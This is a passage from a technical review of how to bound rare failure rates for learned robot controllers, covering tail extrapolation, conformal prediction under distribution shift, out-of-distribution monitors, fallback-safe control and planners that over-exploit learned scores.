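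Extrapolation replaces data with the assumption that errors beyond the threshold already follow the limiting curve, and that the same curve continues past the largest error on record. This assumption can fail when the rarest errors have a different cause. Suppose one person in 100,000 is about to run for a bus. A calibration set of 10,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such person, in which case the fitted curve describes only people who stroll, stop and turn. If every runner leaves the circles, the true miss rate is at least $10^{-5}$, ten times the target, and the confidence interval doesn't account for these misses.

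*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) accepts that any guarantee in a region without data needs additional assumptions, and argues that extreme value theory supplies suitably mild ones. They are weaker than assuming a Gaussian tail, since the data help to choose the tail's shape. But Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the guarantee that ordinary conformal prediction gives for a finite calibration set, and describe this as unavoidable when going beyond the data.

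### Training for the tail

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues object to conformal prediction for pedestrian forecasts because real datasets are often too small to set some data aside for calibration. They also argue that adjusting the prediction regions afterwards does not improve the forecasts themselves. They propose training the forecaster to be calibrated instead.

If a two-dimensional Gaussian forecast is correct, the squared distance between the predicted and actual positions, scaled by the forecast's spread in each direction, follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The loss penalises the difference between this distribution and that of the model's scaled squared distances. A second term penalises errors in the predicted position. With standard training, the nominal 99% regions of Social-LSTM, an established pedestrian forecaster, missed about 11% of positions on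 average across four scenes. The new loss reduced this to about 6%, still about six times the nominal 1%.

They also connected the forecasters to a planner, in 16 pairings of a forecaster with a scene. The new loss raised the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal in 10 pairings, lowered it in 5, and made the robot's paths longer in 15. The forecasts were sometimes less accurate too. For one forecaster on the smallest dataset, the average position error rose from 1.14 to 3.25 metres, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. With the new loss, the robot collided with someone in 7% to 21% of runs, so these results don't show whether the loss helps with rare events.

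*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* aims at extreme outcomes more directly. It forecasts wind speeds at 124 British weather stations and treats speeds above 12.5 metres per second as extreme. The researchers tried adding a penalty for poor tail calibration to the usual training loss. If $m$ outcomes exceed the threshold, $O$ is the occurrence ratio, and $z_{(1)}\le\dots\le z_{(m)}$ are the sorted values of the severity measure $Z$, the penalty is

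$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\,O\,z_{(i)}-\frac{i}{m}\right|.$$

It is close to zero when the forecasts are calibrated in the tail.

The other change they tried was to give the tail more weight in the loss itself. The standard loss, the continuous ranked probability score, adds up the squared differences between the forecast's cumulative probability and the outcome at every possible wind speed. The weighted version counts the differences at wind speeds above the threshold six times as heavily. The table compares each change with standard training for three kinds of model: a simple formula that outputs a bell-shaped distribution, a neural network that outputs the same kind of distribution, and a generative network that produces samples.

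| Model | Change to the loss | Tail calibration error | Overall calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | Penalty | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.8% worse |
| Simple formula | Extra weight | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.1% worse |
| Neural network | Penalty | 2% lower | 16% higher | 0.1% worse |
| Neural network | Extra weight | 49% lower | 10% lower | 0.1% worse |
| Generative network | Penalty | 57% lower | 42% higher | 1.0% worse |
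| Generative network | Extra weight | 49% lower | 1% lower | 0.2% worse |

The 187% increase started from a low overall calibration error in the simple model, and in absolute terms it was smaller than the improvement in the tail. Extra weight on the tail was still the better choice for both networks, because it roughly halved the tail error and hardly worsened calibration elsewhere.

The researchers also trained each network 100 times from different random starting points. The copies had almost the same average score and overall calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely. An engineer who trains one network and checks only its average score therefore gets tail calibration that depends partly on luck. The two changes to the loss reduced this variation in both networks.

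The threshold in this study was only about the 97.5th percentile, so roughly one wind speed in 40 counted as extreme. The researchers wanted to test higher thresholds but didn't have enough data. The penalty depends on the outcomes beyond the threshold, so there is almost no data to compute it from when an event appears only once in the training set. For the robot, an engineer could apply the penalty to close passes, which are much more common than conflicts, but would then have to assume that a model that gets the frequency of close passes right also gets the frequency of conflicts right.

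### Changing the noise in generative models

Generative models that turn Gaussian noise into samples usually can't produce heavy tails, because of the Lipschitz limit. In *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models*, Pandey, Pathak and colleagues (2024) addressed this for diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data a little at a time and then generate samples by starting from pure noise. They replaced the Gaussian noise with Student-t noise in both training and generation. The change needs only a few lines of code and adds one setting, the number of degrees of freedom. Lower values give heavier tails, and very high values give the ordinary model. They made the same change to flow models, which move noise towards data along smooth learned paths, and report better tails there too.

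The diffusion model was tested on hour-ahead forecasts from an American weather dataset. For vertical wind speed, the largest gap in the tail between the cumulative distributions of forecast and real values was 0.345 with Gaussian noise and 0.111 with Student-t noise (3 degrees of freedom). Student-t noise also slightly improved a standard score for the whole forecast distribution, from 0.304 to 0.295, but it raised the typical error of the central forecast by about 11%.

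The best setting differed between quantities. For the amount of liquid water in a column of air, 3 degrees of freedom gave the best tail, reducing the gap from 0.715 to 0.419. With 5 degrees of freedom, the gap was 0.665, but the central forecast and the overall score were better. Forecasts for this quantity remained overconfident with either setting.

Someone therefore has to choose the number of degrees of freedom, and data can guide the choice only within the range of the observations. With 3 degrees of freedom, the chance that the noise exceeds a large distance falls eightfold each time the distance doubles, and with 5 it falls 32-fold. Even if the two settings fit the recorded data about equally well, the probabilities they imply further out can differ by more than the robot's entire margin of safety.

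## Preparing for inputs unlike the training data

Recalibration, conformal prediction and tail-weighted training all use recorded cases to improve a model's probabilities, so they don't help with things the recordings could not contain, such as the driverless street-sweeper. Engineers can prepare for these by limiting how much the conditions of use may differ from the training data. They can also add a runtime monitor, which signals during operation when the model should not be trusted, and a fallback that the system can switch to, such as stopping.

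### Why models stay confident far from their data

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores are $f(x)=Vx+a$, where the matrix $V$ and vector $a$ are constant for that region. A classifier converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between the scores.

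In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà analyze how a classifier of this kind behaves as one input feature grows without limit. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, every score changes at a constant rate. If $V$ has no zero entries there, the predicted probabilities approach fixed values. If each score also changes at a different rate, the probability of one class approaches 1. Ulmer and Cinà adapt this last result from work by Hein and colleagues.

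Suppose the robot's model takes vehicle length as an input, and no vehicle in the training data was longer than 2 metres. If the log-odds of a conflict fall by 3 per metre in the outermost region, a predicted risk of $10^{-5}$ at 2 metres becomes $2.5\times10^{-8}$ for a 4-metre sweeper. The lower figure comes only from extending the slope that the network fitted to shorter vehicles.

The theorem shows that a classifier need not become less certain as inputs get farther from the data. However, it describes a limit, and many strange inputs are not extreme in any single feature. A camera image of a sweeper, for example, has pixel values in the same range as any other image.

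Engineers often try to measure a model's uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of networks trained from different random starting points, and treat a prediction as unreliable if the networks disagree. Ulmer and Cinà prove that ensembles of ReLU classifiers have the same problem under similar conditions. As inputs move farther from the training data, each network's prediction settles at a fixed value, so their disagreement does too. If they all settle on the same class, the disagreement falls to zero. The networks have the same design and learn from the same data, and their training doesn't reward disagreement on inputs outside that data.

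Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested six methods on artificial datasets of points on a plane, for which they knew the true probabilities. All six methods were reasonably well calibrated within 20 or 30 units of the centre, where most training points lay. At distances of 700 to 1,000 units, the four neural-network methods, including an ordinary ensemble, gave predictions with almost no uncertainty. Two nonparametric Bayesian methods became less certain, but only one did so when the two classes had identical distributions. The researchers warn against generalising beyond their three datasets. In one of these, the networks' confident predictions just outside the bulk of the data happened to match the true probabilities.

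Ensembles can do better in regression, where each network outputs a number and there is no softmax to saturate. If the networks have different slopes, their predictions diverge as the input leaves the training range. Ataei and Dhiman (2024) compared several methods on a one-dimensional curve in *DADEE*. An anchored ensemble, which pulls each network towards its own random starting weights, had a calibration error of 0.49 inside the training range and 0.20 outside it. A method that trains a second network to predict the first one's errors had 0.07 inside and 0.24 outside. An engineer who compared these two methods only inside the training range would have rejected the ensemble, even though it had the lower error outside. Combining the two methods gave 0.07 inside and 0.08 outside.

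Robots that act on camera images may use a world model, which compresses each image into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how that state will change after each action. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that such a model can predict a familiar state for an unfamiliar situation. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted the result of driving into that region, it showed the car jumping to a safe position. The predicted state looked ordinary, so a check on that state alone would not have detected the error.

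A related test compared safety filters that used different measures of novelty, with training data from safe runs only. A filter based on the likelihood of the predicted state detected 56% of the unsafe states. One based on the likelihood of the current state together with the planned action detected 87%, and one based on disagreement within an ensemble detected 95%.

Calibrating uncertainty estimates on familiar data can make them worse on unfamiliar data. Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) found this in *When Active Learning Fails*, using models that predict properties of materials. In one experiment, they left every compound containing fluorine out of the training data, and the average error in predicted formation energy was 0.036 electronvolts per atom on familiar compounds and 1.091 on those with fluorine. When they left out iron instead, the error rose only from 0.037 to 0.064. They then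 adjusted the models' stated uncertainties to match the errors on familiar compounds and applied the same adjustment to the compounds left out.

The adjustment sometimes made the uncertainties more accurate on familiar compounds but less accurate on unfamiliar ones. The same could happen with a pedestrian forecaster. Suppose its stated spread on familiar streets is 0.2 metres but its typical error is 0.1, so the engineer halves every spread. On an unfamiliar street, where the stated spread was 0.3 metres and the typical error is 0.6, the error is now four times the stated spread instead of twice. Some adjustments, however, improved the uncertainties on both kinds of compound, and one that failed on familiar compounds still helped on unfamiliar ones.

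### How much a shift can raise the failure rate

A failure rate measured in familiar conditions limits the rate in other conditions only if the engineer can limit the difference between them. Let $P$ be the distribution of encounters in the conditions of the measurement, including how each encounter ends, and let $Q$ be the distribution in use. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

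$$d=\sup_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

Failure is one such event. Calling it $F$, we get

$$Q(F)\le P(F)+d.$$

If the measured rate is $10^{-6}$ and $d=0.001$, the rate in use can be as high as 0.001001, about a thousand times the measured one. This would happen if one encounter in 1,000 now involved a sweeper, every such encounter ended in a conflict, and all other encounters were as before. The fleet would then have about 10,000 conflicts a year instead of ten.

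An engineer can defend a small value of $d$ if the only change is a few new cases. When a share $\lambda$ of encounters comes from a new source and the rest keep their old distribution, $d$ is at most $\lambda$. A company that records whenever its robots leave their mapped area could estimate the share of encounters outside it. But a target of $10^{-6}$ requires a $\lambda$ of about the same size. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 million encounters without a new case, and the company must be able to recognise new cases.

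In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) include a total variation term in their controller's safety guarantee, but note that they can't bound it tightly without further assumptions. The term disappears if the environment and the controller both match those of the calibration runs. The controller matters here because its choices affect what it encounters.

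A different assumption gives a much better bound. If no case becomes more than $M$ times as likely, and $p$ and $q$ are the densities of $P$ and $Q$, then

$$Q(F)=\int_F \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx\ \le\ M\,P(F).$$

Suppose 5% of the measured encounters took place in rain, and the robots move to a city where 20% do. If wet encounters are alike in both cities, and so are dry ones, each wet encounter becomes four times as likely and each dry one slightly less likely. A failure rate of $10^{-6}$ can then rise to at most $4\times10^{-6}$.

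This assumption is reasonable when the new conditions only change the mix of situations the company has already recorded, such as rain, darkness and crowding. It fails for the sweeper, which had a probability of zero before, so no finite $M$ exists. It can also fail for quantities that seem familiar. If walking speeds follow a Gaussian distribution and people in the new city walk one standard deviation faster, speeds more than four standard deviations above the old mean become about 43 times as likely. The density ratio grows without limit at higher speeds, and rare failures may well involve such extremes. Small changes can also multiply. If ten independent features each take a value that is 1.5 times as likely as before, the combination is 58 times as likely.

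Both kinds of change can happen together. If a share $\lambda$ of encounters is entirely new and the rest become at most $M$ times as likely, the failure rate is at most $M\,P(F)+\lambda$. With $M=4$, $P(F)=10^{-6}$ and $\lambda=10^{-5}$, the bound is $1.4\times10^{-5}$, mostly from the new cases. It assumes that every new case ends in failure, so an engineer who wants a lower figure needs evidence about how the robot behaves in situations that nobody recorded.

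### Keeping coverage under a shift

Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees its average coverage only when new cases resemble the calibration cases. Tibshirani and colleagues extended it to covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not. Their method, weighted conformal prediction, weights each calibration case by how much more common its input has become, $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the input densities before and after the shift. In their 2022 overview, Sinha and colleagues describe similar weights as the simplest way to estimate a model's average loss after a covariate shift.

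For a new input $x_{\text{new}}$, calibration case $i$ gets the share

$$\tilde w_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x_{\text{new}})}.$$

The engineer sorts the calibration errors from smallest to largest and adds up their shares in that order. The radius of the region is the error at which the total first reaches $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the allowed miss rate. If the total never reaches $1-\alpha$, the radius is infinite.

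In the rain example, each wet encounter has a weight of 4 and each dry one a weight of about 0.84. The unequal weights make the estimate noisier, so 1,000 calibration encounters give about the same precision as 680 unweighted ones. Weighting increases the amount of data needed even more at very low miss rates. At $\alpha=10^{-6}$, the robot needs about 4 million calibration encounters instead of 1 million to get a finite radius in the rain.

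Weighted conformal prediction requires the engineer to know the weights. An engineer who doesn't know them can estimate them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and converting its output into a ratio, but errors in that ratio become errors in coverage. If the classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, they have no inputs in common and the weights can't correct for the difference. The weights also don't help if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, for example because the brakes have worn.

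Adaptive conformal prediction avoids these requirements by learning from its misses. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use a version that changes the working miss rate $\alpha_t$ after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the region and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate from 0.1 to 0.055, which widens the next region. A hit raises it to 0.105. Whatever process generates the data, the observed miss rate after $T$ predictions satisfies

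$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

After 1,000 predictions with these settings, the miss rate must be between 8.1% and 11.9%.

The method needs to observe each outcome soon after the prediction, and it guarantees only the long-run average miss rate. It can't prevent a miss the first time a robot meets a sweeper. It also becomes impractical when the target miss rate is very low. With $\alpha=10^{-6}$ and the same step size, a single miss pushes the working rate below zero, where the region is infinite, and the rate takes about a million hits to recover. At twenty predictions a second, the robot would be unable to move for almost 14 hours.

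Cao and Bansal avoid infinite regions by capping the radius at a value calibrated on earlier runs. The cap keeps the controller usable, but the guarantee then holds only if new runs resemble the earlier ones.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Sinha and colleagues' 2022 overview mentions detectors that measure an input's distance from the training data and others that estimate its likelihood under a model of that data. Both usually work on features computed by a network, because distances between raw images are a poor measure of similarity. Other detectors use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it, and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of novelty. With an ensemble, the score is how much the networks' predictions disagree. SCOD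 avoids training several networks by checking whether a single network's output for a new input is sensitive to different parameter changes than its outputs for the training data were.

Engineers usually have many familiar inputs but few or no examples of the unfamiliar ones that worry them. They can therefore set a detector's threshold to limit false alarms, but they can't use the same data to limit missed detections. A detector that raises a false alarm in 4% of the fleet's familiar encounters stops the robots about 1,100 times a day, and engineers can't tell from that rate how often it would notice a sweeper.

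No out-of-distribution detector can be guaranteed to work in general. Sinha and colleagues (2023) cite a proof by Fang and colleagues that such detection is not PAC learnable in several settings. A problem is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, has a high probability of getting close to the best achievable error, whatever the underlying distributions are.

Suppose a few training images show squat grey bins. In one city, nearly every squat grey object the robots meet is a driverless sweeper, so the best detector raises an alarm for such objects. In another city, nearly all of them are bins, so the best detector ignores them. The training images are the same in both cases, so an algorithm that learns only from them must produce the same detector for both cities, and that detector will do badly in at least one. The theorem doesn't rule out good detectors for particular kinds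 of novelty, but a developer has to say which kinds a detector is meant to find and test it on those.

Critics also object that detectors measure how unfamiliar an input is, while safety depends on how wrong the model's prediction is. A pedestrian in a carnival costume may be unlike anyone in the training data and still walk as predicted. Sinha and colleagues add in a 2022 overview that the same kind of error can matter more in some situations than in others. A drone that fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar species is less likely to collide with it than a drone that misses a nearby tree is to hit the tree.

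The opposite case, a familiar-looking input that leads to a bad prediction, is more dangerous. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low everywhere because all its members had learned the same motion, which was incorrect in the new zone. Filters that relied on this disagreement, or on the consistency of the model's safety estimates, let the car hit an obstacle.

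Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. The difference grew when the car entered the slippery zone. The filter then widened the range of latent states around its prediction, evaluated safety at the worst one, and intervened early enough to avoid the obstacle. This method measures error directly, but only after it has occurred, so it suits a skid that develops over several time steps better than a sweeper that swings round once while the robot is in front of it.

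### Avoiding unfamiliar situations

A controller can keep further away from obstacles as a novelty score rises. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, tested this with a simulated racing car that had learned to locate small round obstacles from laser scans. After removing outliers, they calculated the largest ratio of position error to novelty score on familiar data. While the car was driving, the controller multiplied this ratio by the current score to get a safety margin.

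When the car met larger squares, triangles and stars, it collided in 18% of 1,000 runs with an ordinary safety filter and in none with the adaptive margin. But when the uncertainty score came from an ensemble, the car got stuck in 66% of runs, because the score rose so sharply that the margin left no way through. With SCOD, it got stuck in 4%. For a simulated four-legged robot in dense fog, the margin reduced collisions from 97 of 100 runs to zero with either score.

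The SCOD margin contained the true distance to the obstacle only 21% of the time, so the lack of collisions doesn't show that the margin bounded the perception error. Yun and Azizan acknowledge that their method is safe only if the uncertainty score rises when it should.

Seo and colleagues' latent safety filter goes further by treating unfamiliar situations as failures to avoid. It works as follows:

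1. The researchers train a world model on recorded runs, and a classifier $\ell(z)$ that is negative when the latent state $z$ is a known failure, such as a toppled block.
2. They train an ensemble of $K$ networks to predict the next latent state as a Gaussian distribution $f_k$, given the current state and action.
3. They measure the ensemble's disagreement with the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_k f_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_k H(f_k).$$

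4. They use conformal prediction on held-out runs to set a threshold $\epsilon$ for $u$, and count any transition above the threshold as a failure too.
5. They train a safety value $V$ and a fallback policy inside the world model.

Here $H$ is a form of entropy, and $u$ estimates the epistemic part of the total uncertainty. If every network predicts the same wide distribution, $u$ is zero.

Leaving out a discount factor used in training, the safety value satisfies

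$$V(z,u)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u),\ \max_a V(z',u')\big\},$$

where $z'$ and $u'$ follow from action $a$ and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. A negative value means that even the best sequence of actions leads to a known failure or an unfamiliar transition. The filter checks the value that the robot's next planned action would lead to. If it is too low, the fallback policy takes over.

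Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. They ran each version from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
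| Known failures and total variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Treating unfamiliar transitions as failures reduced the failure rate by a third compared with the filter for known failures. The version that used the ensemble's total variance combined randomness in the outcomes with uncertainty from a lack of data, and it often stopped the arm from finishing its task. Its slightly lower failure rate could be due to chance.

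The arm still failed in a fifth of runs, and the filter's only formal guarantee is a limit on false alarms for familiar runs. The filter was also sensitive to the choice of threshold. In one simulated-car test, raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised from 95% to 43%. Seo and colleagues add that a transition can count as familiar when the model predicts it wrongly, and that their method assumes the robot starts in a safe and familiar state.

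### Switching to a fallback

The controller that Sinha and colleagues published in 2023 stops using its learned component when a monitor raises an alarm. In their main test, a simulated aircraft taxied down a runway while a network estimated its position from camera images. The researchers had trained the network on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings. In an initial demonstration of 20 runs, rain began after 20 seconds, the position estimates immediately became unreliable, and the aircraft left the runway in every run.

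Their method, fallback-safe model predictive control, requires a recovery set, a set of states in which the system can remain safe without the network. For the aircraft, this set contains the states in which it is stopped on the runway. At every time step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan must reach the recovery set using only measurements that don't depend on the network, despite disturbances and position errors up to a chosen limit. Both plans must begin with the same action, so if the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the aircraft can continue the fallback plan computed while the position estimate was still reliable.

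The monitor used the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. The researchers calibrated it on 100 runs with varied weather, looking at the score at the first moment when the position error exceeded its limit. If $m$ of the calibration runs contain such a fault and the allowed miss rate is $\delta$, the probability of missing a fault is at most

$$\delta+\frac{1}{m+1}+d,$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance between the faults seen in calibration and those met in use.

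In 900 test runs under the same range of weather, the monitor kept missed faults within its limit, with almost no false alarms for limits as low as 5%. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have failed.

This calibration uses faults, so it limits missed faults directly instead of limiting false alarms. But it works only for faults that the engineers can produce in advance. The monitor can improve on a constant alarm only if $m$ is greater than $1/\delta-1$, which requires at least ten faults for a miss rate of 10% and a million for a miss rate of $10^{-6}$. If the aircraft has a kind of fault that wasn't in the calibration data, $d$ could be close to 1.

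*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) describes a simulated car approaching a pedestrian. The car normally relies on the average of ten small networks' forecasts of the pedestrian's motion. When the networks disagree by more than a threshold, the car ignores their forecasts and avoids every position the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed.

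To test the controller, the researchers simulated a pedestrian who walked normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran at the car to force a collision. The monitor recognised 91.3% of this behaviour and raised false alarms on 4.4% of normal behaviour. The controller had no collisions in 20 simulations, but with so few runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 14%. With normal pedestrians, the car got past in 60% of runs, compared with 70% when it always trusted the networks. A car that always used the cautious method never collided but consistently failed to reach its goal.

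The monitor raised more false alarms with Trajectron++, a larger forecasting model trained on real traffic data. It flagged 13.9% of 6,230 normal pedestrian paths and 91.7% of 230 altered ones. Part of the increase in false alarms came from counting a path as abnormal if any step exceeded the threshold. The detection rates cover only one kind of unusual behaviour, which the researchers designed themselves.

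### The fallback needs its own safety argument

A fallback can create new hazards. Sinha and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a simulated drone that must cross a road and land if its camera system fails. One controller flew normally and looked for a landing plan only after the failure. The drone crashed onto the road because it could no longer reach either side. The fallback-safe controller kept a landing site on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only after finding a plan that ended on the far side. Sinha and colleagues assumed perfect fault detection, so the crash was due entirely to the lack of a safe fallback.

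Stopping is safe for the delivery robot on a wide pavement, but it may not be safe in a cycle lane or in front of a sweeper that is about to swing round. An engineer therefore has to show that the robot enters such places only when it can get out without relying on the forecasts. This requirement restricts the robot's behaviour in ordinary encounters, well before any alarm.

The argument also has to cover the fallback's assumptions. Contreras and colleagues' fallback assumes a maximum pedestrian speed. If that limit is 5 metres per second, it assumes a person can travel at most 10 metres in two seconds, but someone on an electric scooter at 7 metres per second travels 14. A higher limit can cover the scooter but leaves the car less space to move.

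Seo and colleagues trained their fallback policy inside the same world model whose errors it is meant to protect against, so those errors can affect both the decision to intervene and the intervention itself. Sinha and colleagues' controller avoids this by using separate measurements for the fallback, but its guarantee requires those measurements to be accurate at all times. If heavy rain disrupts the camera and also makes the runway slippery, the aircraft might detect the camera fault in time and still slide off the runway while braking, unless the engineers allowed for a wet surface when calculating the stopping distance.

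## Testing the model inside the control loop

Assessors usually test a model offline by comparing its probabilities with what happened in recorded encounters. A model can pass this test and still mislead a planner. The planner computes risks for many possible paths, but the robot follows only one, and that choice affects which situations the robot gets into and how people react to it.

### Picking the lowest stated risk

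Suppose the delivery robot's planner considers 100 paths, each with a true conflict risk of $10^{-5}$, ten times the limit. The model's errors are independent from path to path. On a $\log_{10}$ scale they follow a Gaussian distribution with a median of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two-thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 3.2 of the truth. The planner picks the path with the lowest estimate. The lowest of 100 draws from a Gaussian is on average 2.51 standard deviations below the mean, so the risk stated for the chosen path is typically

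$$10^{-5}\times10^{-2.51\times0.5}\approx5.6\times10^{-7}.$$

This is about 18 times too low, and it satisfies the chance constraint. The error is entirely in-distribution and grows as the planner considers more paths.

| Paths considered | Typical risk stated for the chosen path | Understated by a factor of | Chance that at least one path passes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ | 1 | 2.3% |
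| 10 | $1.7\times10^{-6}$ | 5.9 | 21% |
| 100 | $5.6\times10^{-7}$ | 18 | 90% |
| 1,000 | $2.4\times10^{-7}$ | 42 | over 99.9% |

An offline test on all 100 paths would not reveal the problem. The high estimates raise the average estimated risk to $1.9\times10^{-5}$, so the occurrence ratio is about 0.5 and the model appears to overestimate risk. If the robot always drove the path with the lowest estimate, the ratio for the paths it drove would be about 16.

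The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in 2006 as the optimizer's curse. It is weaker when the paths share their errors, because an error common to all of them doesn't change which one looks best. Neighbouring paths past the same person will often share most of their error, so the effect with 100 candidates may be no larger than with far fewer independent ones.

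The curse is also weaker when the paths' true risks differ. If the true risks in the example had a standard deviation of 1 on the $\log_{10}$ scale, the chosen path would typically be about 175 times safer than the median path, and the model would understate the chosen path's risk by a factor of only 3.6. Choosing the path with the lowest estimate is then still a good way to find a safe one, although the estimate remains too low.

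Planners can add their own errors when they estimate each path's risk from only a few sampled futures. *RAP* (2022) compared two ways of planning around a pedestrian over 500 simulated episodes. When the planner estimated the risk from a few ordinary forecasts, it underestimated the risk and gave up safety to follow its intended course more closely. Using a forecaster designed to predict more dangerous outcomes gave safer plans, even with few samples.

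### Planners that exploit learned scores

Several papers from November 2026 measured what happens when a robot's planner searches against a learned model. They used learned scores or predicted images instead of collision probabilities, so their effect sizes don't carry over directly to a chance constraint. But the selection works the same way.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, used the same kind of planner as Serfling and colleagues, with 256 random variations on each plan. A small network, trained on judgments about which of two recorded clips showed better behaviour, ranked the variations. The starting plan came from a policy trained to copy demonstrations or earlier recordings. They ran the planner on the true simulator, so its predictions of the robot's motion were always correct, and varied how strongly it favoured the top-scored plans. The table gives the true return,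 which is the simulator's own measure of success.

| Task | Copied policy alone | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search | True reward, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| One-legged hopper | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
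| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Hard search with the learned scorer did worse than the copied policy on every task in the table. With human labels, hard search never opened the drawer in 20 runs, while the copied policy opened it every time. The hopper result is partly a planning problem, since hard search also lowered the return when the planner used the true reward. The hopper often fell too late for the fall to appear within the planner's 20-step horizon.

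The usual offline check, agreement with held-out judgments, did not reveal the problem. The scorer trained on human labels for the drawer agreed with 97% of them, the highest figure in the study. The scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels agreed with 88%, but its scores for the planner's own candidate plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. Further tests showed that much of the problem with the human labels came from 55 pairs of clips that the person couldn't tell apart. A planner has to compare plans that differ only slightly, and those labels don't capture such small differences.

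Bakshi and Bose also prove a worst-case bound. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the scorer's error across $N$ candidate plans. If the planner puts all its weight on the top-scored plan, the scorer can overstate that plan's advantage over the average candidate by as much as

$$\sigma\sqrt{N-1}.$$

With 256 candidates, this worst case is about $16\sigma$. It occurs when one plan is greatly overrated and all the others are slightly underrated by equal amounts. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, show that if the errors are independent and Gaussian and the candidates are about equally good, the chosen one looks better than it is by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, or $3.3\sigma$ for 256 candidates. This formula slightly overstates the effect when $N$ is small. For the delivery robot's 100 paths, it gives a factor of 33 instead of 18.

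Jia and colleagues studied planners that use a world model to choose the sequence of actions whose predicted result best matches a picture of the goal. They distinguished failures where the planner never tried a good plan that the model would have scored best from failures where the model scored a bad plan above a good one. To tell which had happened, they compared the model's score for a plan known to work with its scores for the planner's candidates.

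On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, one world model failed on 67 of 112 tasks. In every failure, the model rated at least one of the planner's candidates at least as highly as the known solution. The scoring rule worked well on real outcomes, where it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. On the model's predictions, that figure fell to 54%, close to chance. A search four times larger found plans with better predicted scores on 108 of the 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43.

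### When searching harder is safe

Hard search doesn't always lead to exploitation. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, it improved the return on a window-opening task at every number of labels they tried and made little difference on a button-pressing task. With 2,000 synthetic labels instead of 500, hard search was no longer harmful on the drawer task, where the return was 948, compared with 899 for gentle search. It was still harmful on the plate task, where the return was 319, compared with 977 for gentle search.

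Jia and colleagues found little exploitation on two simple two-dimensional tasks, pushing a block and walking through a door in a wall. On the block task, planning with one world model failed in 34 of 96 episodes. In 29 of these, the model would have ranked the known solution above the chosen plan if the planner had tried it, so a larger search raised the number of successes from 62 to 70. The researchers then made the model less accurate by storing its numbers with less precision. In a development set of 32 tasks, the share of failures in which the model ranked a bad plan above the known solution rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at six bits and 91% at four. The tasks and the planner stayed the same, so the increase came from the model's errors.

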